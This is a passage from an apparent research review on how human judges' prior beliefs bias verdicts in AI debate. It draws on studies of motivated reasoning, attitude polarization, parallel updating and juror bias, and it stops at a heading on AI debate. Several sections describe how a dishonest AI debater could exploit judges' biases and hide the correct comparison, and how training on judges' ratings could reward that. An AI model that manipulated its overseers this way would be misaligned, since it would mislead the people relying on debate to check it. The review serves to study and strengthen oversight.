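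The objection about rational updating affects the estimated size of the bias more than the comparison between the camps. Ditto and colleagues' definition of bias covers honest doubt as well as loyalty, so 0.245 measures belief-congruence and probably overstates *m*. This would skew the comparison only if prior beliefs distorted one camp's figure more than the other's. Even if the camps aren't equally biased, both showed substantial bias, so a developer who recruits judges from only one of them won't remove it.

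### Choosing skilled judges

The original gun-control result, even if correct, is not a good reason to avoid skilled judges on political questions. High numeracy raised accuracy in all four cells of the table of advantages above, by an average of about 17 points, though by little when the answer was unwelcome. Skilled judges would therefore be right more often, but also more divided by party. A larger share of their remaining mistakes would fall on questions where the truth was unwelcome, which would make those mistakes easier for a dishonest debater to predict. Stagnaro and colleagues' figures don't show this drawback. In them, skilled judges are more accurate whether or not the truth is welcome, and they favour welcome answers as much as other judges do.

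Selecting for skill therefore improves accuracy without removing the bias, so a developer would have to measure or correct the bias separately. It is also unclear how far these findings apply to experts, because a nine-question numeracy test doesn't measure knowledge of criminology or experience in weighing testimony. Kahan's studies of legal fact-finding are more relevant to that question.

Debate might help with the error that Kahan and colleagues describe, in which a capable person stops checking as soon as she reaches an answer she likes. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before they answered. Highly numerate participants were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation when it contradicted their beliefs. Participants showed a general partisan lean, but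 there was no sign that numeracy increased it. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's site, questioned whether the experiment was a convincing replication.

Making the right comparison easier to see can help too. When Yu and Opfer drew the proportions as shaded lines of equal length, 56% of participants answered correctly, against 43% with the table. The improvement was about the same for guns as for skin cream. *Motivated Numeracy*, a Stockholm University conference abstract by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reports that simplifying a numerical problem significantly reduced ideological bias.

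An honest debater could do both jobs by showing a judge who would have stopped at 223 that 75% is less than 84%. But nobody in these experiments was trying to keep participants from seeing the right comparison. A dishonest debater would try to, and could give a judge who likes the wrong answer new reasons to believe it.

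## Does reading both sides push opponents apart or move them together?

In a debate, the judge hears the best case for the answer she likes and the best case for the answer she dislikes. Hearing both might moderate her view, or she might accept the case for the answer she likes, find fault with the other, and end up more certain than she began. Many psychologists and political scientists came to expect the second, worse outcome, largely because of one experiment on capital punishment.

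### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies that reached opposite conclusions on whether the penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates before and after states introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

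For each study, the student first saw only the result and rated how it had changed her views, on a scale from −8 to 8. She then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. She rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining her ratings, and reported again how her views had changed.

Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other. Opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, meaning that people rate the same evidence more highly when it fits their views. The students also reported attitude polarization, which means that people with opposing views move further apart after the same evidence. The table gives the average change in support for capital punishment that each camp reported:

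| What the student had just read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study that found deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result of the study that found the opposite | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study that found deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study that found the opposite | +0.7 | −0.8 |

After seeing only the results, both camps of students said their views had shifted in the direction of the evidence. After reading the criticisms and replies, each camp said that both studies had moved it toward its own side. A debate adds criticism and reply to the evidence, so if these reports were accurate, debate would make disagreements between judges worse.

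### Reported change and measured change

The students' reports may not have been accurate, because Lord and colleagues asked them how much their views had changed instead of asking for those views a second time and calculating the difference. A student who has just written an essay defending her position may feel more committed to it and say that her view has changed, even if she would answer the original question the same way.

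In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that polarization depended on how it was measured. In their four studies, people again rated congenial essays more highly, and on capital punishment they reported moving apart. But when the researchers measured attitudes before and after reading, they found no polarization. On affirmative action, people didn't even report moving apart. The researchers had also expected participants who reported polarizing to write especially strong essays afterwards, but those participants didn't.

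Some people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that this happened infrequently. They counted people as genuinely polarized only if they moved from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they started out neutral and took a side.

Political scientists took up the idea after Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, reported that people argued against arguments that challenged their views, accepted supportive ones with little scrutiny, and ended up with stronger attitudes. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) points out that Taber and Lodge let participants choose which arguments to read, so people on opposite sides didn't necessarily see the same evidence. A debate judge has no such choice. But choosing what to read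 can't be the whole explanation. Jern and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Taber and two coauthors that presented opposing arguments on eight issues, in which people with strong prior beliefs still moved apart and people with weak ones did not.

### Evidence assigned at random

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) make a more basic objection to the 1979 experiment. All 48 students read the same mixed pair of studies, so nobody knows what they would have believed after reading something else. Even an accurate before-and-after measurement would combine the effect of the evidence with the effect of thinking about capital punishment for an hour. To isolate the effect of the evidence, researchers have to randomly assign people to read different evidence.

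Guess and Coppock ran three experiments to test for what they call backlash, which occurs when evidence for a position makes someone less favourable to it than she would otherwise have been. Researchers cannot observe backlash in one person, because no one can both read the evidence and not read it. Guess and Coppock therefore used an earlier survey to group participants by their existing views, then compared averages within each group.

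The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. Participants saw graphs suggesting that strict gun laws went with less gun violence, or with more, or they saw nothing. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people from Mechanical Turk each watched two videos, which could both be for a higher minimum wage, both against it, or one of each. A small comparison group watched neutral videos about wage regulations. The third experiment adapted the 1979 materials for 686 people, also from Mechanical Turk, who each read two reports on capital punishment. Each report found that it reduced crime, that it increased crime, or nothing conclusive. (These counts follow the later *Errata*, which correct several figures but none of the conclusions.)

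The table shows some of the estimated effects, adjusted for participants' characteristics. "Supporters" are people who already favoured stricter gun laws, a higher minimum wage or capital punishment.

| Outcome | Evidence | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share favouring stricter gun laws | For | +2 points | +1 point |
| | Against | −3 points | −7 points |
| Preferred minimum wage | Two videos for | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
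| | Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that capital punishment reduces crime (1 to 7) | Each report for | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| | Each report against | −0.20 | −0.36 |

All twelve estimates are in the direction of the evidence, though several are small enough to be due to chance. Across all the outcomes Guess and Coppock measured, 23 of 24 estimates were in that direction, and the exception was close to zero. On capital punishment, each side moved more in response to the evidence against its own view, the reverse of what the students in the 1979 study reported. As in the election experiment, the limits of the scale may partly explain this.

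The camps sometimes moved by different amounts. Going from two reports against deterrence to two reports for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point in both camps, but it raised support for capital punishment by 0.68 points among supporters and only 0.23 among opponents. Opponents apparently accepted the evidence about crime as readily as supporters did but still based their view of the policy mostly on other considerations. A judge could likewise concede a debater's factual point without changing her answer to a moral question.

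Participants who received one item on each side most resemble judges in a debate. They provide the most sensitive test for the preference term *m*, because if the two items roughly cancel, *m* should push the camps in opposite directions. The camps did not clearly diverge. People who watched one video for and one against a higher minimum wage wanted a higher wage than people who watched neutral videos, by $0.60 among opponents, $0.46 among moderates and $0.49 among supporters. On capital punishment, readers in both camps who saw one report on each side believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than those who saw two inconclusive reports. The wage figures need some caution because the videos mentioned specific amounts that may have served as anchors, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a small *m*.

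One pairing of videos also spread opinions out. The standard deviation of the preferred wage was $4.28 among people who watched it, compared with $2.77 in the neutral group. Backlash would widen the spread, but as Guess and Coppock note, so would people moving in the same direction by different amounts. Averages can also hide individuals who move in the opposite direction. The experiments therefore show that backlash was not typical of either camp, but they don't rule it out for some individuals.

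Guess and Coppock also review earlier reports of backlash, and the evidence is mixed. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false news story, such as one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, could strengthen belief in it. Another team later ran 36 versions of that design on different issues and found the effect in only one. However, correcting myths about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get one, and that result replicated.

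### How parallel is parallel?

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extends the claim to a larger set of randomized experiments and many policy issues. He argues for parallel updating, in which people with opposing views move in the same direction and by similar amounts after seeing the same evidence. An opinion article, video or research summary typically has an effect of about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that effect remains after ten days.

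One of these experiments used a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans on Mechanical Turk and by 0.54 points among Democrats. In a separate sample of congressional staff, journalists, lawyers and other policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 and 0.29 points. Coppock counts this as clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, and both parties did move toward the article's position, but the effect on Republicans was about twice as large. On Mechanical Turk, the difference is hard to attribute to chance, and because Republicans already liked the flat tax more, the parties ended up further apart. Republicans may have moved more partly because the article disclosed Paul's party.

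Coppock's claim applies to facts and arguments but not to what he calls group cues, which tell people where a party or another group stands. Learning that congressional Republicans support a bill usually makes Republicans like it more and Democrats like it less. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply outside an experiment, because ordinary political arguments often contain both. A policy debate could divide judges if one debater mentioned who supports the policy.

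It is also unclear how well the findings apply to heated disputes. Guess and Coppock used fairly dry material, and they suspect that people might move apart where the two sides routinely insult each other. They acknowledge that someone arguing with an opponent might react differently from someone reading alone. A judge does not have to argue, so she is more like their participants, but AI debaters trained to win might well make the exchange heated.

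### Same evidence, opposite verdicts

People can update in parallel and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives an answer a 0.2 probability of being true and a believer gives it 0.8. Both hear arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3:1 in its favour, and both update correctly. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the believer's from 4:1 to 12:1. A second independent round of the same strength would raise them to 9:4 and 36:1.

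| Judge | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Believer | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

After one round, both judges have moved toward the answer but still give opposite verdicts. The sceptic changes her verdict only if the arguments favour the answer by more than 4 to 1, and the believer only if they count against it by more than 4 to 1. Between those limits, the verdicts stay split whichever side has the better arguments.

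The scale affects whether the two judges seem to move in parallel. In log-odds, each judge has moved by 1.10 and the distance between them is unchanged. In probability, the sceptic has moved 23 points and the believer 12, so they seem to be converging. Comparing how far two camps moved on a survey scale therefore doesn't prove whether they gave the evidence equal weight.

Typical persuasive effects are much weaker than 3 to 1. If one article raised the sceptic's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, its likelihood ratio would be about 1.33, and she would need five independent articles of that strength to change her verdict. A good debate should provide stronger arguments than a single article, but a judge who starts far from the truth may need several such arguments.

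Parallel updating is also compatible with some bias. Suppose each judge has an *m* of 0.19 toward her own side, roughly what Stagnaro and colleagues' results implied. Arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 then move the believer's log odds by 1.29 and the sceptic's by 0.91. Both move in the direction of the evidence, and a survey would need many participants to detect the difference. Backlash appears only when *m* is larger than the log of the likelihood ratio, which here is 1.10. The experiments on backlash therefore rule out a large *m* in the average participant, but provide little evidence about one as small as the misread tables suggested.

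### Disliking an argument and being moved by it

In the randomized capital punishment experiment, 118 participants received one report on each side, as in the 1979 study. Guess and Coppock (2020, online appendix) analysed their responses by the original method. Supporters rated the report that agreed with them 3.2 points better conducted than the other, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points better. Supporters also said they had moved 2.6 points toward capital punishment, and opponents 3.1 points away from it. The original findings therefore replicate, even though comparisons between randomly assigned groups in the same experiment show both camps moving with the evidence.

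People can evidently call an argument weak and still move toward its conclusion. Guess and Coppock make this point, citing *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999), which puts biased and unbiased learning into one formal model. The earlier example of a source that is either always right or guessing shows how this can happen. The judge thought less of the source when it contradicted her, but gave its message the same weight either way. A second judge with the opposite belief would think less of the source when it agreed with the first judge, but would also give its message the same weight either way. Researchers would find biased assimilation if they asked the two judges to rate the messages, and parallel updating if they measured the judges' beliefs.

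Coppock similarly argues that theorists of motivated reasoning confuse how people feel about a message with how it changes their views. This distinction accounts for the pattern in his data, but it doesn't show that relying on ratings is harmless. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in a 2026 paper in *Cognition*, report that people's ratings of everyday arguments depend more on their prior beliefs than on the quality of the arguments. Developers who train debaters on judges' ratings of speech quality will largely be rewarding agreement with the judge, even if the judge's beliefs would have moved toward the better argument.

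### When unbiased people should move apart

Polarization isn't always an error when it occurs. Jern and colleagues first consider two people who agree on how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and differ only in their prior belief. These two shouldn't move in opposite directions, because the likelihood ratio they share determines which way each should move. It would therefore be a mistake for them to move apart, but also to move toward each other, which people often consider reasonable.

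Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues imagine two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

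They give a similar account of the 1979 experiment. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment thinks it 80% likely that the penalty deters murder, but only 20% likely that most experts agree. She also assumes that studies find the truth 90% of the time when the expert consensus is right. When the consensus is wrong, researchers' biases make a study equally likely to come out either way.

She now reads one study on each side. She thinks that if the penalty deters murder, the experts are probably wrong, and she would expect contradictory studies. If it doesn't, she thinks the experts are probably right and the studies should mostly have agreed. On her assumptions, this pair of results has a probability of 0.218 if the penalty deters murder and 0.122 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her belief that the penalty deters murder rises from 0.80 to 0.88. An opponent with the mirror-image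 beliefs falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they are further apart than before they read the mixed evidence.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the data can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned this way. To see how common such cases are, they generated random probabilities for the three simplest kinds of problem in which people can properly diverge. Between 5% and 12% of the simulated problems produced divergence, depending on the kind. Divergence is therefore a minority outcome even in problems that allow it, but it is common enough that a researcher can't infer bias from polarization alone.

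For a debate, this suggests looking for the belief that makes two judges read the same evidence differently. If the judges disagree about whether the published studies are trustworthy, another study won't help, but the debaters can argue about that question directly. A judge who changes her mind about it will also change her mind about what the studies show. This works only if the debaters can offer evidence on the underlying question that both judges accept.

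### Who won, and who moved

Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied written debates on debate.org, where two users argued and other users voted for a winner. They found that voters' political and religious ideology explained whom they found persuasive better than the debaters' use of language did. A vote for a winner does not measure whether the voter's beliefs changed, so this finding is not strong evidence that arguments barely matter.

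After hearing arguments that favour one answer by 3 to 1, the sceptic gives that answer a probability of 0.43 and the believer gives it 0.92. They disagree if an experimenter asks which answer is probably true, but agree if asked which side moved them. Asking who argued better falls in between, because some voters will credit the side that moved them and others the side they think is right. In the log-odds equation, a verdict depends on the prior odds, the arguments and *m*, while a change of belief depends only on the arguments and *m*. Prior beliefs can therefore predict votes very well even when every voter responds to the arguments in the same way.

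Developers face the same choice when they decide what to reward. Suppose an honest debater raises the sceptic's probability for the true answer from 0.20 to 0.43. If the reward depends only on her verdict, the debater earns nothing, as it would for silence, so training can't distinguish its good arguments from useless ones. If the reward is her probability for the true answer, the debater earns 0.23 more than it would for silence. This would still reward a debater for exploiting her *m*, but it would also reward arguments that move her towards the truth without changing her verdict.

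Counting verdicts can also mislead anyone who tests whether debate works. Suppose the answer is true, and half of a hundred judges start out like the sceptic and half like the believer. Before the debate, 50% of them would choose the true answer. After arguments of 3 to 1 in its favour, 50% still would, although every judge is closer to the truth and the average probability they give it has risen from 0.50 to 0.68. Counting verdicts can also hide the effect of misleading arguments. If a dishonest debater instead persuades all hundred judges that the evidence is 3 to 1 against the true answer, the sceptics' probability for it falls to 0.08 and the believers' to 0.57, but 50% of the verdicts are still correct.

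## How far do jurors' prior attitudes decide verdicts in adversarial trials?

In a jury trial, as in a debate, two opposing advocates try to persuade lay people, who then choose between them. Psychologists have studied jurors since the 1950s, and Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or simulated, published by the end of 1999. Researchers can measure how much verdicts depend on the attitudes jurors bring with them, but they can seldom tell how often jurors are right, because they rarely know whether a real defendant is guilty.

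### The size of the link

Much of the American research concerns attitudes to the death penalty because of a legal dispute over jury selection. When prosecutors seek a death sentence, US courts exclude potential jurors whose opposition to the penalty would keep them from following the law. Defence lawyers objected that the people who remain are also more inclined to convict, although guilt is a separate question from punishment.

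A meta-analysis by Allen, Mabry and McKelton (1998) found an average correlation of about 0.174 between supporting the death penalty and voting to convict. If half of a group of 100 supporters and 100 opponents voted guilty, this correlation would mean guilty votes from about 59 supporters and 41 opponents, even though the attitude accounts for only 3% of the variation in votes.

Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, showed 288 people a two-and-a-half-hour video of a simulated homicide trial. On the first ballot, 78% of those who could have served on a capital jury voted guilty, against 53% of the 30 people whom a court would have excluded. The difference persisted after an hour of deliberation. Despite the 25-point gap, the correlation between eligibility and first-ballot vote is about 0.17, because the excluded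 group was so small.

News coverage before a trial has a similar effect. Steblay, Besirevic and colleagues (1999) combined 44 tests with 5,755 participants and found a correlation of 0.16 between exposure to negative coverage and judging the defendant guilty. In the same hypothetical jury pool, 58% of jurors who saw negative coverage would judge the defendant guilty, compared with 42% of those who didn't. Hoetger and colleagues (2022) also found that negative coverage raised conviction rates. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a meta-analysis of 98 effects, found that coverage favourable to the defendant made people less likely to think him guilty. This evidence supports a causal claim better than the research on attitudes does, because experimenters can assign news stories at random, whereas people who support the death penalty differ from opponents in many other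 ways.

Researchers dispute whether publicity has as much effect in real courts. Cal State Fullerton's *Pretrial Publicity Effect Is Limited* describes work by Jon Bruschke, who examined all US federal murder trials over three years and found equal conviction rates in cases with heavy publicity and cases with none. He argues that laboratory studies exaggerate the effect, partly because jurors in real cases have longer to forget what they read. But well-publicised cases may attract better defence lawyers or more cautious judges, which could hide a real bias. *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* tested 115 community members on a real trial whose coverage they had encountered in daily life. Their judgments also leaned the way the coverage did. Publicity probably does bias jurors outside the laboratory, but it is hard to say by how much.

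Attitudes matter more when they bear directly on the question jurors must decide. O'Neil, Patry and Penrod (2004), in *Exploring the Effects of Attitudes Toward the Death Penalty*, used a 15-item scale in 11 studies of capital sentencing and found that general support for the death penalty had a large effect on the sentence people chose. This is unsurprising, since sentencing jurors decide whether someone should die rather than what happened.

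### Why an attitude changes a vote

The 59-to-41 split corresponds to a shift of about 0.35 in log-odds in each direction, roughly twice what the misread tables in the earlier section implied. But the preference term *m* does not necessarily account for all of this shift, because an attitude can change a juror's vote without distorting how she reads the evidence.

A juror who leans toward conviction may simply have different prior odds of guilt. The Juror Bias Scale, a 17-item questionnaire described in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, partly measures how strongly a person believes that people accused of crimes generally committed them. Courts tell jurors to presume innocence, so a strong belief of this kind is improper in a trial, but it isn't a failure to update correctly on the evidence.

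Prior attitudes may also lead a juror to demand less proof. A juror who thinks it ten times worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one should convict only if she puts the probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 0.91. A juror who thinks the two errors equally bad should convict above 0.50. If both put the probability at 0.80, they should vote differently even if they agree about every piece of evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center summarises national survey data from the 1990s in which supporters of the death penalty were nearly twice as likely as opponents to say that letting the guilty go free is the worse error.

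Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), in *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, examined whether people with different attitudes to the death penalty also differ in how they interpret evidence and how much proof they require. They showed 36 eligible jurors a video in which a prosecution witness and a defence witness gave conflicting accounts of an assault. Those who could have served on a capital jury interpreted the testimony more favourably to the prosecution than those a court would have excluded. From this and a second study, Thompson and colleagues concluded that both interpretation and the required level of proof may help turn attitudes into verdicts. The first study is small, and its participants' attitudes may reflect honest differences in how much they trust the police.

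A debate judge who only has to say which answer is more likely has a threshold of 0.50, so her prior attitudes can't affect the verdict by shifting the threshold. They can if she thinks one mistake is more dangerous than the other, for example that approving unsafe code is worse than rejecting safe code.

### How an early lead grows

A juror who arrives without an opinion can still become biased through predecisional distortion, the habit of reading new information as favouring whichever option she is leaning towards before she makes a final decision. Researchers first studied it in consumers, and Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo (2001) looked for it in jurors.

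Their participants read a case one item at a time. After each witness statement, they marked which side it favoured, which verdict they were leaning toward, and how confident they were that this verdict would win in the end. These answers alone can't reveal distortion, since a juror may lean toward the plaintiff because the statements do support him. Researchers also need to know how someone with no preference would rate the same item. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, set out the usual way to calculate distortion. A control group rates each item in isolation. The researcher subtracts the control group's average from the participant's rating, then counts the difference as positive if it favours the option the participant preferred just before reading the item, and negative if it favours the other option.

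Say the control group gives a neutral statement an average of 5.0 on a scale from 1 (strongly suggests not guilty) to 9 (strongly suggests guilty). Three invented jurors read it in the middle of a trial:

| Leaning before the statement | Her rating | Difference from control | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 5.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Not guilty | 4.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Guilty | 4.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

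The average distortion is 0.37, but their average rating is 4.97, almost the same as the control group's, so the bias can't be seen from average ratings alone.

*Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (American Psychological Association, 2001) reports Carlson and Russo's results. Among 248 students, who judged either a civil or a criminal case, 75% showed some distortion of the evidence toward the verdict they favored at the time. Among 148 people from the jury pool of a Wisconsin courthouse, 85% did, and their distortion was about twice as large. Random error alone would give about half of any group a positive score, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. Distortion also grew as participants became more confident in the verdict they favored, which is a more telling result.

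Incentives for accuracy don't seem to stop people from distorting evidence to favor whichever option is ahead, according to earlier work that Nurek and colleagues cite. In their own first study, 96 family doctors and residents read cases with two possible diagnoses, and 43 others served as controls. The doctors underrated evidence for the trailing diagnosis by 0.89 points on an 11-point scale, but overrated evidence for the leading one by only 0.20 points, which could be chance. If debate judges behave like these doctors, they will underrate good points made by the debater who is behind.

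Pretrial publicity can lead jurors to favour one side early. Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004), in *Understanding pretrial publicity*, found that mock jurors who had seen negative coverage of the defendant distorted their reading of testimony more in the prosecution's favour, and that this distortion statistically accounted for their higher rate of guilty verdicts. Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough, in *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, found that coverage favouring the defendant also affected distortion and verdicts.

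In the log-odds equation, *m* now favours whichever side is ahead rather than a fixed side. Suppose a juror starts at even odds and hears one item that favours guilt 1.5 to 1, then four neutral items, then one that favours innocence 1.5 to 1. The first and last items cancel, so her probability of guilt should finish at 0.50. But if she shifts the odds of each item after the first toward guilt by a factor of 1.2, the neutral items raise her odds of guilt from 1.5 to about 3.1, and the last item, which she counts as only 1.25 to 1, lowers them to about 2.5. She finishes at 0.71. With the same evidence in reverse order, she would finish at 0.29.

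In *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, Marshall (2015) suspected that Carlson and Russo might have found so much distortion because none of their evidence clearly supported either side. She asked 301 people from Mechanical Turk to judge a man accused of embezzling from his employer. They read six items of evidence, with the strongest item for one side first, the strongest for the other side last, and four neutral items in between. Participants distorted the evidence toward whichever side had the strong opening, even when the materials told them which side each of the first items came from. But the order made no detectable difference to the verdicts. About 74% voted not guilty, which left less room for a difference, and ratings of the evidence did correlate with votes. It is fairly clear that an early lead changes how people rate later arguments, but much less clear how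 often it changes their decisions.

Some of the measured distortion may also be sound reasoning. Marshall's control group rated each item of evidence with a different defendant and a different crime, so that raters would not begin to favor one verdict. But an item can reasonably mean more when seen with other evidence from the same case. A large cash deposit is unremarkable until a juror learns that cash went missing the day before, and a juror who then finds the deposit suspicious would receive a positive distortion score. Order effects on final beliefs, which Little and Nunnari used as their test, are better evidence of error.

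### Attitudes matter most in close cases

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that juries had just heard. Judge and jury agreed in roughly 78% of criminal trials. To explain the disagreements, Kalven and Zeisel proposed the liberation hypothesis, that jurors follow the evidence when it is clear but doubt about it frees them to follow their sentiments.

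Devine, Buddenbaum and colleagues (2009) used questionnaires from 179 criminal jury trials to test the hypothesis that influences that shouldn't affect verdicts matter mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. The strength of the evidence strongly predicted the verdict, and several of these influences, including pretrial publicity, fit the hypothesis. The study supports the hypothesis without proving it, because the influences were not randomly assigned and knowing the verdict may have led trial participants to rate the evidence as stronger.

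The pattern would appear even if doubt did nothing to free anyone's sentiments. Suppose attitudes always push a group's log-odds of voting guilty by 0.35 in each direction:

| Conviction rate without the push | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 41% | 17 points |
| 88% | 91% | 84% | 7 points |
| 95% | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

Prior attitudes shift jurors' judgments by the same amount in every row, but they change fewer votes in the lower rows because fewer jurors there are close to the threshold. Kalven and Zeisel's psychological explanation may still be true, but the verdicts can't establish it.

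A juror's prior attitude changes the most verdicts when the juror is near even odds. Two equally skilled AI systems debating a difficult question will often leave a lay judge in that position. If the honest debater can present clearly stronger evidence, the same attitude does far less harm.

### What people see in a video

Jurors' attitudes can affect even what they think a recording shows. In *Construing Motive in Videotaped Killings*, Goodman-Delahunty, Greene and Hsiao (1998) studied how attitudes toward the death penalty affect the motives people attribute to a killer they watch on tape. Dan Kahan and his coauthors studied the same problem with recordings that divide people politically.

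The first recording came from a case that reached the US Supreme Court, *Scott v. Harris* (2007). A Georgia deputy had ended a car chase by ramming the fleeing driver's car, leaving him paralysed. Eight of the nine justices thought the police video so plainly showed the driver endangering the public that no reasonable jury could side with him, so his claim never went to trial. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Roughly three-quarters agreed that the police were justified in using deadly force. Liberals, Black people, people on low incomes and people with egalitarian values were more likely to disagree with the Court. Kahan and colleagues objected to the Court calling identifiable groups of citizens unreasonable, though they did not argue that the majority was wrong about the chase.

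That study can't separate the effect of loyalty from that of experience. Someone who has seen police behave badly has reason to suspect that a chase was unnecessary, and would bring different prior odds to the same film from someone who hasn't. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) therefore varied the protesters' cause but kept the video the same. Its 202 participants watched a demonstration that police had broken up and acted as jurors in the protesters' lawsuit. Half were told that the protesters were outside an abortion clinic and opposed abortion, and half that they were outside a military recruitment centre and opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers. People with opposite values disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened anyone, and the groups' positions reversed when the cause changed.

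The images were identical, which makes this stronger evidence than the car chase. But it shares the weakness that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand identified in outcome switching, because viewers can infer more from the cause than whom to like. Someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that protesters block doors more often at clinics than at recruitment centres would be right to interpret a blurry scuffle differently in each place. Identity-protective cognition probably explains part of the result, and honest expectations may explain another part.

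Professional judges were less swayed by their politics than the public was in a study by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. The study gave two legal problems to 253 sitting judges, as well as lawyers, law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether people who left water containers in a desert had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border, and others that a construction crew had left them for its own workers. Members of the public tended to divide along political lines, according to whom the law would punish. The judges mostly agreed with one another regardless of their politics, and the lawyers agreed nearly as much. Yet on matters outside the law, such as the risks of climate change, the same judges were divided much as the public was.

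Kahan and colleagues concluded that legal training and experience protect judgement, but only on legal questions. The evidence for this is good but narrow, because the problems concerned what a statute means, not whether a witness was lying, and the judges knew that researchers were watching. The study is a reason to recruit debate judges with professional experience of the kind of question at issue, but it gives no reason to expect a good judge of contracts to be even-handed about immigration statistics. However, developers most want to use debate for questions where nobody has such experience.

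### Selection and instructions

Courts try to limit juror bias by questioning prospective jurors before the trial, in a process called voir dire, and by instructing those selected. Lawyers can ask the judge to dismiss anyone who seems unable to be fair, and can remove a limited number of others themselves. This removes some people with strong opinions, but the court has to rely largely on what prospective jurors say about their own impartiality.

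Plaintiff Magazine describes a study by Hannaford-Agor and Waters, who observed the questioning of 704 prospective jurors in 18 California criminal trials. Judges were significantly less likely to excuse people who said they could be fair and impartial. Relying on these assurances makes sense only if people know their own biases, but *Pretrial Publicity's Effects on Jurors' and Judges' Decisions* (2024) concludes that jurors who believe they can ignore what they have read about a case typically can't, and that judges' efforts to restore their impartiality typically fail.

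Jury selection can also introduce a bias. Thompson (1989), in *Death Qualification After Wainwright v. Witt and Lockhart v. McCree*, reports that excluding opponents of the death penalty removes 11% to 17% of otherwise eligible jurors. The exclusion is meant to leave jurors who can follow the law on punishment. But in Cowan and colleagues' experiment, the people it would remove were less inclined to convict than those it would keep, so it also biases the decision about guilt. The Supreme Court allowed the practice in 1986, even assuming that the research was right.

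Attitudes still influence jurors who pass the questioning. The Capital Jury Project interviewed people who had served in capital trials, and Foglia (2024) notes that lawyers or judges had questioned all 1,198 jurors in the sample about the death penalty beforehand. *An Overview of Significant Findings from the Capital Jury Project* (2021) reports that those who had supported the penalty before trial were much more likely to vote for it. Because the interviews took place after the trials, some jurors may have remembered their earlier views as closer to the sentence they chose than they really were.

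There is little evidence that instructions reduce juror bias either. Every participant in Carlson and Russo's experiments watched a 20-minute official video that warned them against "hasty opinions or conclusions", and most still distorted the evidence. No group skipped the video, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little. *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), which did include a comparison, found that an educational video about bias did not reduce the effect of publicity. In *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias*, a special instruction about implicit bias had no significant effect on verdicts, but mock jurors who didn't receive it also showed none of the expected bias, so there was none to correct. Carlson and Russo were more hopeful about a specific warning not to lean either way until all the evidence is in, and cited unpublished evidence that people can largely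 avoid distortion once they know about it.

### From the courtroom to an AI debate

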